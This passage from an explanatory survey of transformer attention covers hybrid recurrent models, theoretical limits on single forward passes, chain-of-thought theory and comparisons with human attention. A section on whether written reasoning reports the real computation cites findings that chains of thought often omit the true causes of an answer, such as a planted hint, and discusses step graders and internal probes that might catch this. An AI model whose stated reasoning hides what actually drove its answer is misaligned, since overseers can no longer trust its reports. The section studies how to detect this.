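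The retrieval scores are for versions of the two models that used the same method to adapt to long texts. The further training stage differed slightly, since the hybrid used the data mixture prepared for a larger Olmo and merged two training runs. More importantly, the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced had attended only to a window of recent tokens. The hybrid still has full attention in every fourth layer, so the comparison shows only that a model can do without most of its attention.

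Li and Merrill compared the same two models token by token. The hybrid's advantage was largest on content words such as nouns and verbs, to which it gave about 4 per cent more probability on average. The advantage was about 2.4 per cent on function words and nearly vanished on repeated phrases, where copying is enough. In constructed tests, the hybrid did better at remembering which person or object had which attribute, and the transformer did better at choosing the right closing bracket. In smaller runs at 1 billion parameters, a purely recurrent model was worse than the models with attention at predicting tokens that could be copied from the text.

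### Whether the mechanisms are the same

Models with equal scores may use the same procedure or different ones. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined small models trained to recall which value went with a key. Transformers and a recurrent design named Based solved the task completely, Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and two other designs, H3 and Hyena, failed. Transformers and Based used induction, storing each association at its place in the text before the model was queried for it. Most of the state-space models instead seemed to work out the association only at the end, in a single layer. Mamba also used induction, but through its short convolutions, which mix each token with its immediate neighbours, rather than through its recurrent state.

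The results on other tasks are similarly mixed. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested whether models could infer the state of a hidden process from the sequences it generated. Mamba did at least as well as a transformer, with an average error of 0.024 bits against 0.049, and arranged its internal vectors in the same geometric pattern. But it built up the information gradually, whereas the transformer eliminated possibilities in distinct steps. An LSTM failed at the task. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) examined how models recall facts and found some patterns that Mamba shares with transformers and others that differ.

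Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how softmax attention layers and recurrent layers work together in a hybrid model. They gave Qwen3.5-9B eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the network off after a given layer, retrieval rose above chance only if the part they kept included layer 19, a softmax attention layer. Retrieval also depended on the recurrent layers. Switching off the first three reduced accuracy from 100 to 1 per cent, even with all the attention layers still in place.

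To find out what the recurrent layers do, Zeng and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same eight entries but different questions. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19, at the last position, from one prompt into the other. In 99 per cent of cases the model then answered the question from the first prompt. The recurrent layers had determined which entry softmax attention looked up in layer 19, mostly through their effect on the attention query. When the query was computed without those three layers, layer 19 picked the right entry only about half the time. When the keys were computed without them, it always picked the right entry.

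When Zeng and colleagues switched off the three layers, layer 19's attention to the right entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for the loss.

They also moved such layers between model families. IBM's Granite 4.0 is a hybrid that uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. Without the block that builds its query, the 1-billion-parameter version answered 1 per cent of the questions. When the corresponding block from a small Qwen3.5 took its place, connected through fitted linear maps, the model answered 92 per cent. Layers with different update formulas had evidently learned interchangeable versions of the same step. They tried four transfers, all on a single artificial task, and one worked poorly.

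If models without softmax attention can learn to recall facts or infer a hidden state, then softmax attention isn't necessary for those abilities, and its formula can't fully explain why transformers have them. The explanation has to involve something the architectures share, such as the training task or the ability to route information based on its content. The formula is more useful for explaining how the architectures differ, such as why transformers are good at exact copying and why their memory use grows with the length of the text.

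This test is limited because the strongest results come from hybrids, which keep some softmax attention, and the evidence about models without it comes mostly from small networks and artificial tasks. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls it an open question whether having to compress a text into a fixed-size state changes the concepts a model learns.

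## Reasoning over many written steps

Attribution graphs and activation swaps explain one forward pass at a time, and one pass produces one token. A model that has learned to reason in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and the answer can depend on all of them.

### How a written token becomes input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a formula. Let f(x) be the token that the network produces for a text x, and let a dot stand for joining two pieces of text. Then

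f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The text after k + 1 steps is the text after k steps with one more token at the end.

Within a pass, information can only move from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 10 can read what layer 9 left at earlier positions, but not what layer 11 computed there. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*, information can therefore go through only as many steps as there are layers, however long the text is. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token produced at the top of the network enters at the bottom on the next pass, so every layer can work on it.

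A single attention map cannot cover an answer written over many steps. A model with 1,000 heads computes two million sets of attention weights to write 2,000 tokens. A map for the last token might show heads attending to "42" in "so the total is 42", but the model computed 42 in earlier passes.

### Parity

Theorists have proved several limits on what a transformer can do in one pass, and these limits suggest why written steps help. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Working out whether "not not not true" is true requires solving the same problem.

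Hahn first considered hard attention, a simplification in which each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. He proved that one can always fix a small share of the bits, say 10 per cent, so that nearly all the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. A long enough string must therefore contain a bit that has no effect on the network's output, even though flipping it changes the right answer.

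Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. If a head spreads its weight evenly over the string and its values are the bits themselves, flipping one bit changes the head's output by 0.1 in a string of 10 bits and by 0.0001 in a string of 10,000. Hahn proved that in any softmax transformer with fixed parameters, the effect of one symbol on the final vector shrinks in this way, in proportion to 1/n for a string of length n. The rest of the network responds smoothly to its input, so it can't give very different predictions for two nearly identical vectors. As the strings get longer, its predictions about parity approach chance.

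Hahn says that this limit concerns inputs of unlimited length. For any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that solves parity up to that length, though it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights. The same applies to his result about matching brackets. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that two layers of softmax attention are enough to generate correctly nested brackets up to any fixed depth, so the limit appears only if the depth is unbounded.

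### The mother of Ana's mother

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit on a task closer to ordinary use. They chose function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of some children, including "The mother of Ana is Bea," and then the mothers of those women, including "The mother of Bea is Cleo." The question is who the mother of Ana's mother is.

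Suppose also that the model has only one attention layer, that each sentence counts as one token, and that the layer has to produce its answer at the token "Ana". A head there computes its query from "Ana", so it can find the sentence about Ana's mother. To find the sentence about Bea's mother, it would need a query that contains "Bea", but all the heads in a layer compute their queries before any of them has retrieved information from other tokens. The layer would therefore have to retrieve the whole second list at once, because any woman on it could be Ana's mother.

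Peng and colleagues prove that it can't do this if the list is long. They imagine three people who compute the layer's output together. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of exponentials, so Faye can work out her share of both sums and send it. If a head's output has d entries, she sends d + 1 numbers for each of the H heads, or H(d + 1)p bits at p bits per number.

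Writing out a list of n mothers, each of whom could be any of n women, takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists must lead to the same message. Those lists disagree about at least one woman, and if she happens to be Ana's mother, Xavier can't know the answer. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If a model has 8 heads of 64 dimensions, as in the 2017 transformer, and uses 16-bit numbers, Faye's message has 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. The second list needs more bits than that once it has about 855 women. For random lists of 2,000, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 20 per cent.

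A second layer removes the obstacle, because its heads can compute their queries after the first layer has fetched "Bea". A written step also removes it, because once the model writes "Ana's mother is Bea", the next pass starts from "Bea". Peng and colleagues agree that a short chain of thought can plausibly solve the problem, but they prove that longer compositions (the mother of the mother of the mother, and so on) can force a single-layer model to write more and more steps as n grows. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to models with any fixed number of layers. It treats each attention layer as one round of messages and shows that composing a long enough sequence of functions is still hard for these models.

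Peng and colleagues also give examples of chatbots getting such questions wrong. In January 2024, they told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard that Aig is the son of Bef and Caf is the son of Aig, and asked whether Aig has any grandchildren. All three said yes, although the text doesn't settle it. Peng and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and the theorem doesn't explain them, because the models had many layers, they were allowed to reason step by step, and the family had three members rather than hundreds.

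### One pass as a shallow circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a more general limit by comparing a forward pass with a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. In these circuits, each gate may read any number of inputs and take a majority vote, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube.

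Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such circuits can reproduce any forward pass if the number of bits used to store each value in the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for values far more precise than anyone could use in practice, so greater precision wouldn't remove the limit.

If a widely held conjecture is true, TC⁰ doesn't include solving systems of linear equations or many planning problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the conjecture is unproven. No one has ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Like Hahn's results, the bound concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a particular network might still solve every system of equations that anyone gives it.

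The bound also doesn't apply to models that read their own output, and Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper shows how much difference this makes. For example, parity becomes easy. Given 1 0 1 1, a model can write after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0), which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one input bit, however long the string is.

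The general proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find out which symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the current position on the tape, looks for the last step at which the machine was at that position, and reads what it wrote there. In this way, the written text serves as memory. These are the main results, for an input of length n:

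| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The positive results in the middle rows assume a slightly modified transformer. Its heads divide their attention equally among the positions with the highest score and can't read their own position, and it rescales vectors in an unusual way. For the last row, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that works with ordinary softmax attention.

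The extra power comes from the growing number of passes, not from the words themselves. He and colleagues argue that a model that feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token gains nothing fundamental if it does so a fixed number of times. The same applies to diffusion models, which produce a whole text at once and revise it in a fixed number of rounds. Filler, such as a row of dots, lets the network compute at more positions in parallel but adds no sequential steps.

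### What the theorems leave open

He and colleagues tested these ideas on a task in which order matters. The model reads a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the final orientation. Guessing is right 1.7 per cent of the time. According to He and colleagues, no constant-depth circuit can do noticeably better than that on long lists. This claim must also rest on a conjecture, because if TC⁰ equalled P, such a circuit could track the rotations perfectly.

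He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the orientation after every rotation, and these models were always right for lists of up to 128 rotations. When they replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. Models that had learned to answer without writing the steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This fits the theory well, since each additional layer allows more steps in sequence.

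Other results in the paper fit the theory less well than He and colleagues suggest. Some of their models were trained to write down only every second orientation, or every fourth, and so on, and their accuracy stayed at chance. But a four-layer network can follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so the theory allows it to handle two at a time, even though training didn't produce a network that does.

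Larger models raise the same problem. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62 per cent of the time for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, it never got above 3 per cent, even for four rotations. A two-layer network can learn to follow eight rotations in one pass, so a lack of depth can't explain these failures. Without its chain, the model also did no better on two easier versions of the task that a constant-depth circuit can solve.

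A theorem about what a transformer can't compute doesn't explain a particular failure well unless the task is long enough for the theorem to apply. Theorems about what a transformer can compute prove that some setting of the parameters would solve a problem with enough written steps, but not that training finds that setting. Even a model that gives the right parity may use a different procedure from the one in the proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

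### The "split-brain" argument

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the architecture. When he asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and that the difference is 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software version numbers, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Both models could correctly explain how to compare two decimals. Zhang calls this gap between explaining and doing a "computational split-brain syndrome", and he expects it to persist across model families and sizes unless the architecture fundamentally changes.

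His argument has three parts:

1. A token's vector averages over the many contexts in which the token appears, so a number never gets a clean mathematical meaning.
2. Attention can pick out the numbers and the operation but can't produce a new number, and MLP layers can only approximate exact operations.
3. Training on next-token prediction teaches a model to describe procedures and to carry them out as two separate skills, with nothing that connects them.

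The example is weak evidence for an architectural limit. To compare 9.9 with 9.11, a model has to check that the whole numbers are equal and that 9 is greater than 1. That takes very few steps, so none of the theorems above rules it out. Claude Sonnet 4 also got this comparison right as an example while explaining the method, so it evidently can produce the right answer, even though it gives the wrong one in another context. The software versions suggest instead that the model has learned two ways to order such numbers and sometimes uses the wrong one.

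The second part of the argument conflicts with the experiments on rotations. At every step, the small transformers had to combine one of 60 orientations with one of 60 rotations, giving 3,600 possible cases. With mistakes in only 1 per cent of steps, they would have got about 28 per cent of the lists of 128 rotations right. They got all of them right, so their steps were effectively exact. Zhang could reply that this is a memorised table, not a general rule, and that no fixed network can store a table for numbers of every size. But people don't memorise such a table either. They add long numbers digit by digit with a small table and a sheet of paper, and a model can use its chain of thought in place of the paper.

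Zhang limits his claims to models without tools or explicit reasoning steps, and he regards both as workarounds for the underlying problem. This seems right for tools. When a model writes a short program and other software runs it, the network receives the result as new tokens but hasn't done the calculation itself. Zhang cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models did better by writing programs for an external interpreter than by calculating in a chain of thought, a result that the model and interpreter achieved together.

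The same network, with the same parameters, produces every written step, so it would be odd to exclude the chain of thought when asking what a transformer can do.

Later results are clearly against Zhang on that question. He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Replacing the model's chain of thought with filler lowered its score by 82 percentage points, so it must have solved at least 82 per cent of the problems with the chain intact. The model may have seen some of these problems in training, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every step was correct. But such scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers can't reliably carry out procedures they can describe. Only a narrower claim holds up, that models are much worse at such tasks when they have to answer in one pass.

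Zhang's third point also has some support from another area. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may come from a different process than the one that produced the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum described carrying the 1, but the model had computed the sum another way. This raises the question of whether a chain of thought is any more trustworthy.

### Whether the written steps report the computation

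A chain of thought can be necessary for the answer without being an accurate record of how the model reached it. Suppose a model solves parity by writing "cat" whenever the count of 1s so far is even and "dog" whenever it is odd. The model needs these words to get the answer right, but a reader would learn nothing from them and might be misled. He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or even readable.

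Their experiments with mathematical problems show how the finished chain affects the answer. They let a model finish its reasoning, changed the text, and then forced the model to answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, replacing the chain with filler cost four models between 52 and 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of the problems, and the largest did best. Keeping only the first part of the chain gave these results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME problems:

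| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Chains in which that part already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The values in the two columns are close at every length. When the answer wasn't yet in the text, the model apparently could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass.

He and colleagues also shuffled the chains. Randomly reordering the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or test, presumably because the sentence with the answer was still readable. Randomly reordering the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute this to a single pass being unable to put the tokens back in order. Alternatively, the model may never have learned to read scrambled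 text.

He and colleagues shuffled the sentences after the model had finished writing them in order, so this result doesn't show whether the order mattered to the reasoning. To find out whether a particular sentence influenced what came next, an experimenter has to intervene while the model is still writing. For example, the experimenter could replace "so x = 4" with "so x = 5" and let the model continue. If the later steps use 5, they depend on that sentence. If the model goes back to 4, it may have corrected the error, or the later steps may never have depended on the sentence. It is therefore better to have the model write many alternatives at that point, continue from each, and compare how often the final answer changes.

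Adding up the attention that later sentences give to earlier ones is a way to look for important steps with less computation, but it has the familiar weaknesses of attention maps. It is best used to choose which sentence to change, and changing that sentence then tests whether it matters.

None of these methods can reveal a reason that the model left out. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but changes to C when the question includes the remark "A professor thinks it's C." The remark must have influenced the answer. If the chain of thought contains only other grounds for C, it has omitted a cause. He and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer. A chain that includes the hint may still be incomplete, since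 there may be other influences that nobody tested.

Training gives little reason to expect the written steps to reflect fully how a model reaches its answer. He and colleagues trained some of their small models further by reinforcement learning, basing the reward only on the final answer. These models got 71 to 80 per cent of lists of 32 rotations right with their written steps and performed at chance without them. A reward like this makes useful steps more likely, whether or not they are easy to follow.

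Some developers therefore train a second model to grade each step. If the grader reads the chain in a single pass, the limits on a single pass apply to it too. He and colleagues conclude that it can check a chain reliably only if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation. If the chain omits a long computation between two steps, the grader would have to redo it to know whether the second step is right.

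### What a model could say but doesn't

Ideally, a check on the written steps would compare them with something inside the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that could help. It looks for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never writes those words.

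MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which measures how an internal activation affects the model's eventual output and averages that effect over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here showing how much each part of a later vector changes when a part of an earlier one changes slightly. In an invented example, strengthening one direction raises the score of "France" by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in three different texts, while strengthening another raises it by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens would connect only the first direction with "France". The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say "France" from effects that depend on one particular text.

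Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they find this way the J-space. They report that a model can describe what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it on request and keep that concept there, use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, and pass its contents to many other computations. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The Texas features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to get from Dallas to Austin were a similar unwritten step, though researchers found them with a different method.

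When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, correct grammar and simple factual recall mostly didn't depend on the J-space. J-space patterns affected performance on the tasks that relied on them, even though they were smaller in magnitude than other representations.

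The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. The same representations also carry intermediate steps and feed many different computations, which is more informative because the selection method doesn't guarantee it. The blocking experiment supports this second finding, but it disables several abilities at once, so it can't show what the J-space contributes to each.

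The paper compares the J-space with the global workspace, a theory of the human brain in which a small part of processing becomes available for report and deliberate thought while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to those exchanges. Their commentary is valuable as expert criticism but isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

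The lens could help identify chains of thought that leave out something that influenced the answer. If "professor" were active in the J-space while the model wrote an argument for C that never mentioned the professor, that would be a good reason to distrust the argument, and one could then suppress the concept to see whether the answer changed back to B. But finding nothing suspicious in the J-space wouldn't show that the chain of thought could be trusted, because most of what the model computes never enters the J-space.

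## Transformer attention compared with human attention

Readers can easily picture a person concentrating when researchers write that a head "attends" to a word. Researchers borrowed the term in 2014, three years before the transformer, for one step in machine translation. Whether the term helps anyone understand a language model depends on how much that operation has in common with human attention.

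### How the word entered machine translation

A neural translation system in 2014 typically had two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and the other wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, since a sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as one of five. They kept a vector hⱼ for every source word instead. Before writing each word, the second network scores all of these vectors against its own current state s. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network reads the weighted average c:

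eⱼ = a(s, hⱼ)

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

The function a is a small neural network. For systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Unlike the old system, the new one did not get much worse as sentences grew longer. Transformers later replaced a with the product of a query and a key, but kept the softmax and the weighted average.

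Bahdanau and his co-authors mostly called this "alignment", the usual term for matching words across two languages. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) counts over twenty uses of "alignment" in their paper and only three of "attention". They used "attention" to explain the mechanism intuitively, saying that the network that writes the translation decides which parts of the source to pay attention to.

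Bahdanau and colleagues also printed the attention weights as greyscale maps. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the system skipped two words and put its weight on "Area" to produce "zone", then worked backwards through "Economic" and "European". They reported that such maps agreed well with their intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg's term for this criterion is plausibility, so people were judging attention maps by their plausibility from the beginning.

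### What psychologists mean by attention

Psychologists have no single definition of attention either. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, identifies "the flexible control of limited computational resources" as the common core. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, distinguishes how much a system can focus on at once, its ability to select what matters for its current goals, and the tendency of new or changing stimuli to draw its attention.

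The limit on capacity is easy to measure in people. In a visual search task, a person might look for the one red vertical bar among bars that are either red or vertical, but not both. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) reports that each additional object in such a task typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search, so going from 10 objects to 40 adds between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds. Many theories attribute this to attention moving from one object to the next.

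An attention head scores every available position at once, so it has no such queue. A longer text needs more computation, but the head can still score every position. The head is limited because its weights must sum to 1 and it returns one vector of fixed size, however many positions it reads. This fixed output size prevents a single layer from naming the mother of Ana's mother when the lists are long. Lindsay sees a similarity to biology here, since attention lets a network choose what passes through a bottleneck as the need arises.

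Transformer attention is more like human attention in how it selects among inputs. Woodman describes recordings from single neurons in area V4 of the monkey visual system. One neuron fires strongly at a red vertical bar and weakly at a green horizontal one. When both bars are in the region it responds to, it fires at roughly the average of the two rates. But if the monkey is searching for the red bar, the neuron responds as though only the red bar were there.

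An attention head's arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose two positions have values of 60 and 10. Equal weights give an output of 35, and weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give 59. Softmax also divides every term by a total. Lindsay reports that visual attention is thought to act through circuits that similarly divide a neuron's response by the activity around it.

Goals are harder to compare. In another experiment that Woodman describes, monkeys saw a target object, then a blank screen, and then an array of objects to search. Neurons that respond most strongly to the target kept firing at a raised rate while the screen was blank, which suggests that the brain was holding the goal in memory before the search began. Goals don't fully control attention, though, because an irrelevant object that stands out, such as a red shape among green ones, can draw it away from the target.

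In the 2014 translation system, the state of the network writing the translation determined where it read, so that state was a rough counterpart to a goal. Lindsay thinks the self-attention of the 2017 transformer has less in common with biological attention. The source words exchange information with each other regardless of what output is required. She suggests that the nearest psychological analogue may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". *From generative AI to the brain* similarly suggests that stimulus-driven attention, rather than goal-driven attention, could be a variant of self-attention.

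This fits the half of the 2017 transformer that processes the source sentence, but it fits a decoder-only model less well, because instructions and text are part of one sequence and a query can reflect both. For example, the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku find the opposite of "small" depend on features for "opposite" in their queries.

The causal mask imposes an order that people don't have to follow. An instruction at the end of a text can affect which earlier vectors the model uses from then on, but it can't change those vectors. A person who gets the instruction last can reread the whole text with it in mind.

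*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also objects that the brain has separate circuits for deciding whether a stored item may influence anything else. A head's weights rank items as part of the same operation that retrieves them, so no separate mechanism can hold an item back. That is true of a single head, but training can lead layers to divide some of the work. In the hybrid model that Zeng and colleagues studied, the recurrent layers largely set the query, and a softmax layer then fetched the matching entry. Engineers can also add external control. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes Self-Selected Attention Span, which trains a model to write down the passages it needs so that software can mask the others.

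The comparison has also led to a hypothesis about the brain. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain selects information early or late in processing. *Brain-AI convergence* suggests that the neocortex might select at every level, as a transformer does at every layer, which would explain why the apparent site of selection changes with the task. The success of transformers isn't evidence for this hypothesis.

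### A weighted average from 1964

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the name "attention" is a mistake. In the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi argues that the operation is kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964.

Suppose you want to estimate the price of a flat of 90 square metres. You know that one of 80 square metres sold for 200,000, one of 95 for 260,000 and one of 140 for 400,000. Kernel smoothing averages the known prices and gives more weight to flats of similar size. A function called the kernel, K, measures the similarity. With a bell-shaped kernel ten square metres wide, the three flats score 0.61, 0.88 and almost 0. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.41, 0.59 and 0, and an estimate of about 236,000. In general, with known points xᵢ, known outputs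 yᵢ and a new point x₀, the estimate is

Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

If the kernel is the exponential of a scaled dot product, after a learned matrix has acted on each point, this is the attention formula. The numbers from the first worked example, "Keep this in", fit it exactly:

| Kernel smoothing | Attention head | "Keep this in" |
|---|---|---|
| New point | Query | (1, 2), at "in" |
| Known points | Keys | (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) |
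| Known outputs | Values | (4, 0), (0, 0.1), (1, 1) |
| Kernel values | Exponentials of the scaled scores | 2.03, 16.92, 8.34 |
| Sum of the kernel values | Denominator of softmax | 27.29 |
| Estimate | Output of the head | (0.60, 0.37) |

Each head in a layer is a smoother with its own kernel. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing this observation in 2019.

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so averaging prices of 200,000 and 260,000 will never produce an estimate of 300,000. The same limit applies when an attention head averages its value vectors, which is one reason a transformer needs other parts to compute anything new.

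But the word "similarity" can be misleading. Shalizi says that a kernel should be largest when the two points are identical, and a head's learned matrices don't have to meet this condition. The discordance heads in Haiku attend to "banana" when the color does not fit, and the odd-one-out head gives low scores to a country's own cities. In these heads, training has produced a kernel that is large for things that don't belong together. We therefore can't tell what a head attends to just from knowing that it is a kernel smoother.

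### The name, and two contrasts with people

Shalizi calls the name "attention" a "wishful mnemonic". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. Naming a routine UNDERSTAND, for example, doesn't show that it understands anything.

One way to test whether the name "attention" misleads is to substitute a neutral one and see whether the conclusion still seems to follow. "The head paid 62 per cent of its attention to 'this'" sounds as if the model concentrated on "this". "The smoother gave 'this' a weight of 0.62" leaves open how large the weighted vector was, and in the worked example it was tiny. So the name "attention" encourages the mistake that the 2019 experiments were about.

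Shalizi gives two reasons why the operation isn't attention. The first is that human attention selects, while a head gives some weight to every available vector. He is strictly right about softmax, because an exponential is never zero, but in practice nearly all the weight can go to one position. If one token among 1,000 scores 10 points above all the others, it gets 96 per cent of the weight.

Human attention isn't completely selective either. Lindsay reports that attention typically raises a neuron's firing rate by 20 to 30 per cent, and *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources* notes that people can't completely suppress distracting information. Human and transformer attention therefore differ in how selective they are, although people don't seem to need anything like an attention sink.

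His second reason is that what people attend to depends on their current state, whereas a head only compares the new point with the available ones. This is nearly true of the first layer, where the query reflects little more than the current token and its position. In layer 40, the query is computed from a running vector to which the previous 39 layers have added their results, including information drawn from the instructions.

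A standard language model's attention weights depend only on its parameters and the text it is given, so while its parameters stay fixed, it computes the same weights for the same text every time. People's attention also varies with tiredness, stress and the promise of a reward, as Lindsay describes, and it changes with experience. Woodman reports that people find a target faster in an arrangement of objects they saw up to a month earlier, even though they don't recognise the arrangement.

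Shalizi writes that attention's identity with kernel smoothing "takes nothing away from the incredibly impressive engineering accomplishment" of making language models work. Capable researchers promoted kernel methods for years and achieved nothing comparable. If he is right about the formula, it can't explain the models' success alone, and the explanation must include what training does with many such smoothers in a deep network.

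### Questions, labels and lookups

Teachers often explain an attention head with a different analogy, in which each position asks a question (the query), earlier positions have labels (the keys), and those whose labels match the question give an answer (the value). In one version, the positions are people standing in a line, each holding a word, who can question only the people behind them.

The picture correctly separates where a head reads, which the QK circuit determines, from what it copies, which the OV circuit determines. Its one-way line corresponds to the mask. It also predicts that what a position reads in one layer can improve its query in the next. Induction heads fit the picture well. At the second "Aunt", the head looks for a token that followed an earlier "Aunt", and it finds "Sally" because a head in an earlier layer has marked "Sally" as following "Aunt".

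A matching label doesn't fully determine how much attention a position gets. People in a line could each decide independently whether to answer, but softmax makes the positions compete, so a new strong match reduces the share of all the others. In the concordance heads, the useful information lies more in whether anything gets through from "banana" than in what gets through. A label also need not describe the word at its position. In one text, the "a" in "a real laugh" carried information about Zambia. A single head can also look for several unrelated things, such as the one that handles line breaks, long words and years.

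The words "query", "key" and "value" suggest a database. As far as Shalizi can tell, they come from thinking of attention as a continuous version of an associative array, a data structure that returns the value stored under a given key. The analogy correctly predicts that a model can retrieve items by content. For example, if a list includes "mango=wood", a model can find the value of "mango" wherever the entry appears.

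The comparison with a database fails when the match isn't unique. Suppose the list contains both "mango=wood" and "mango=iron", and a head matches them equally well. A database would return one value, both, or an error, but the head returns a vector halfway between the two, which isn't a stored value. If "mango" isn't in the list, a database returns no result, while the head still returns an average of the stored values. The kernel picture predicts both results. Unlike a database, a head also doesn't keep its contents from one text to the next.

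### Comparing model attention with where people look

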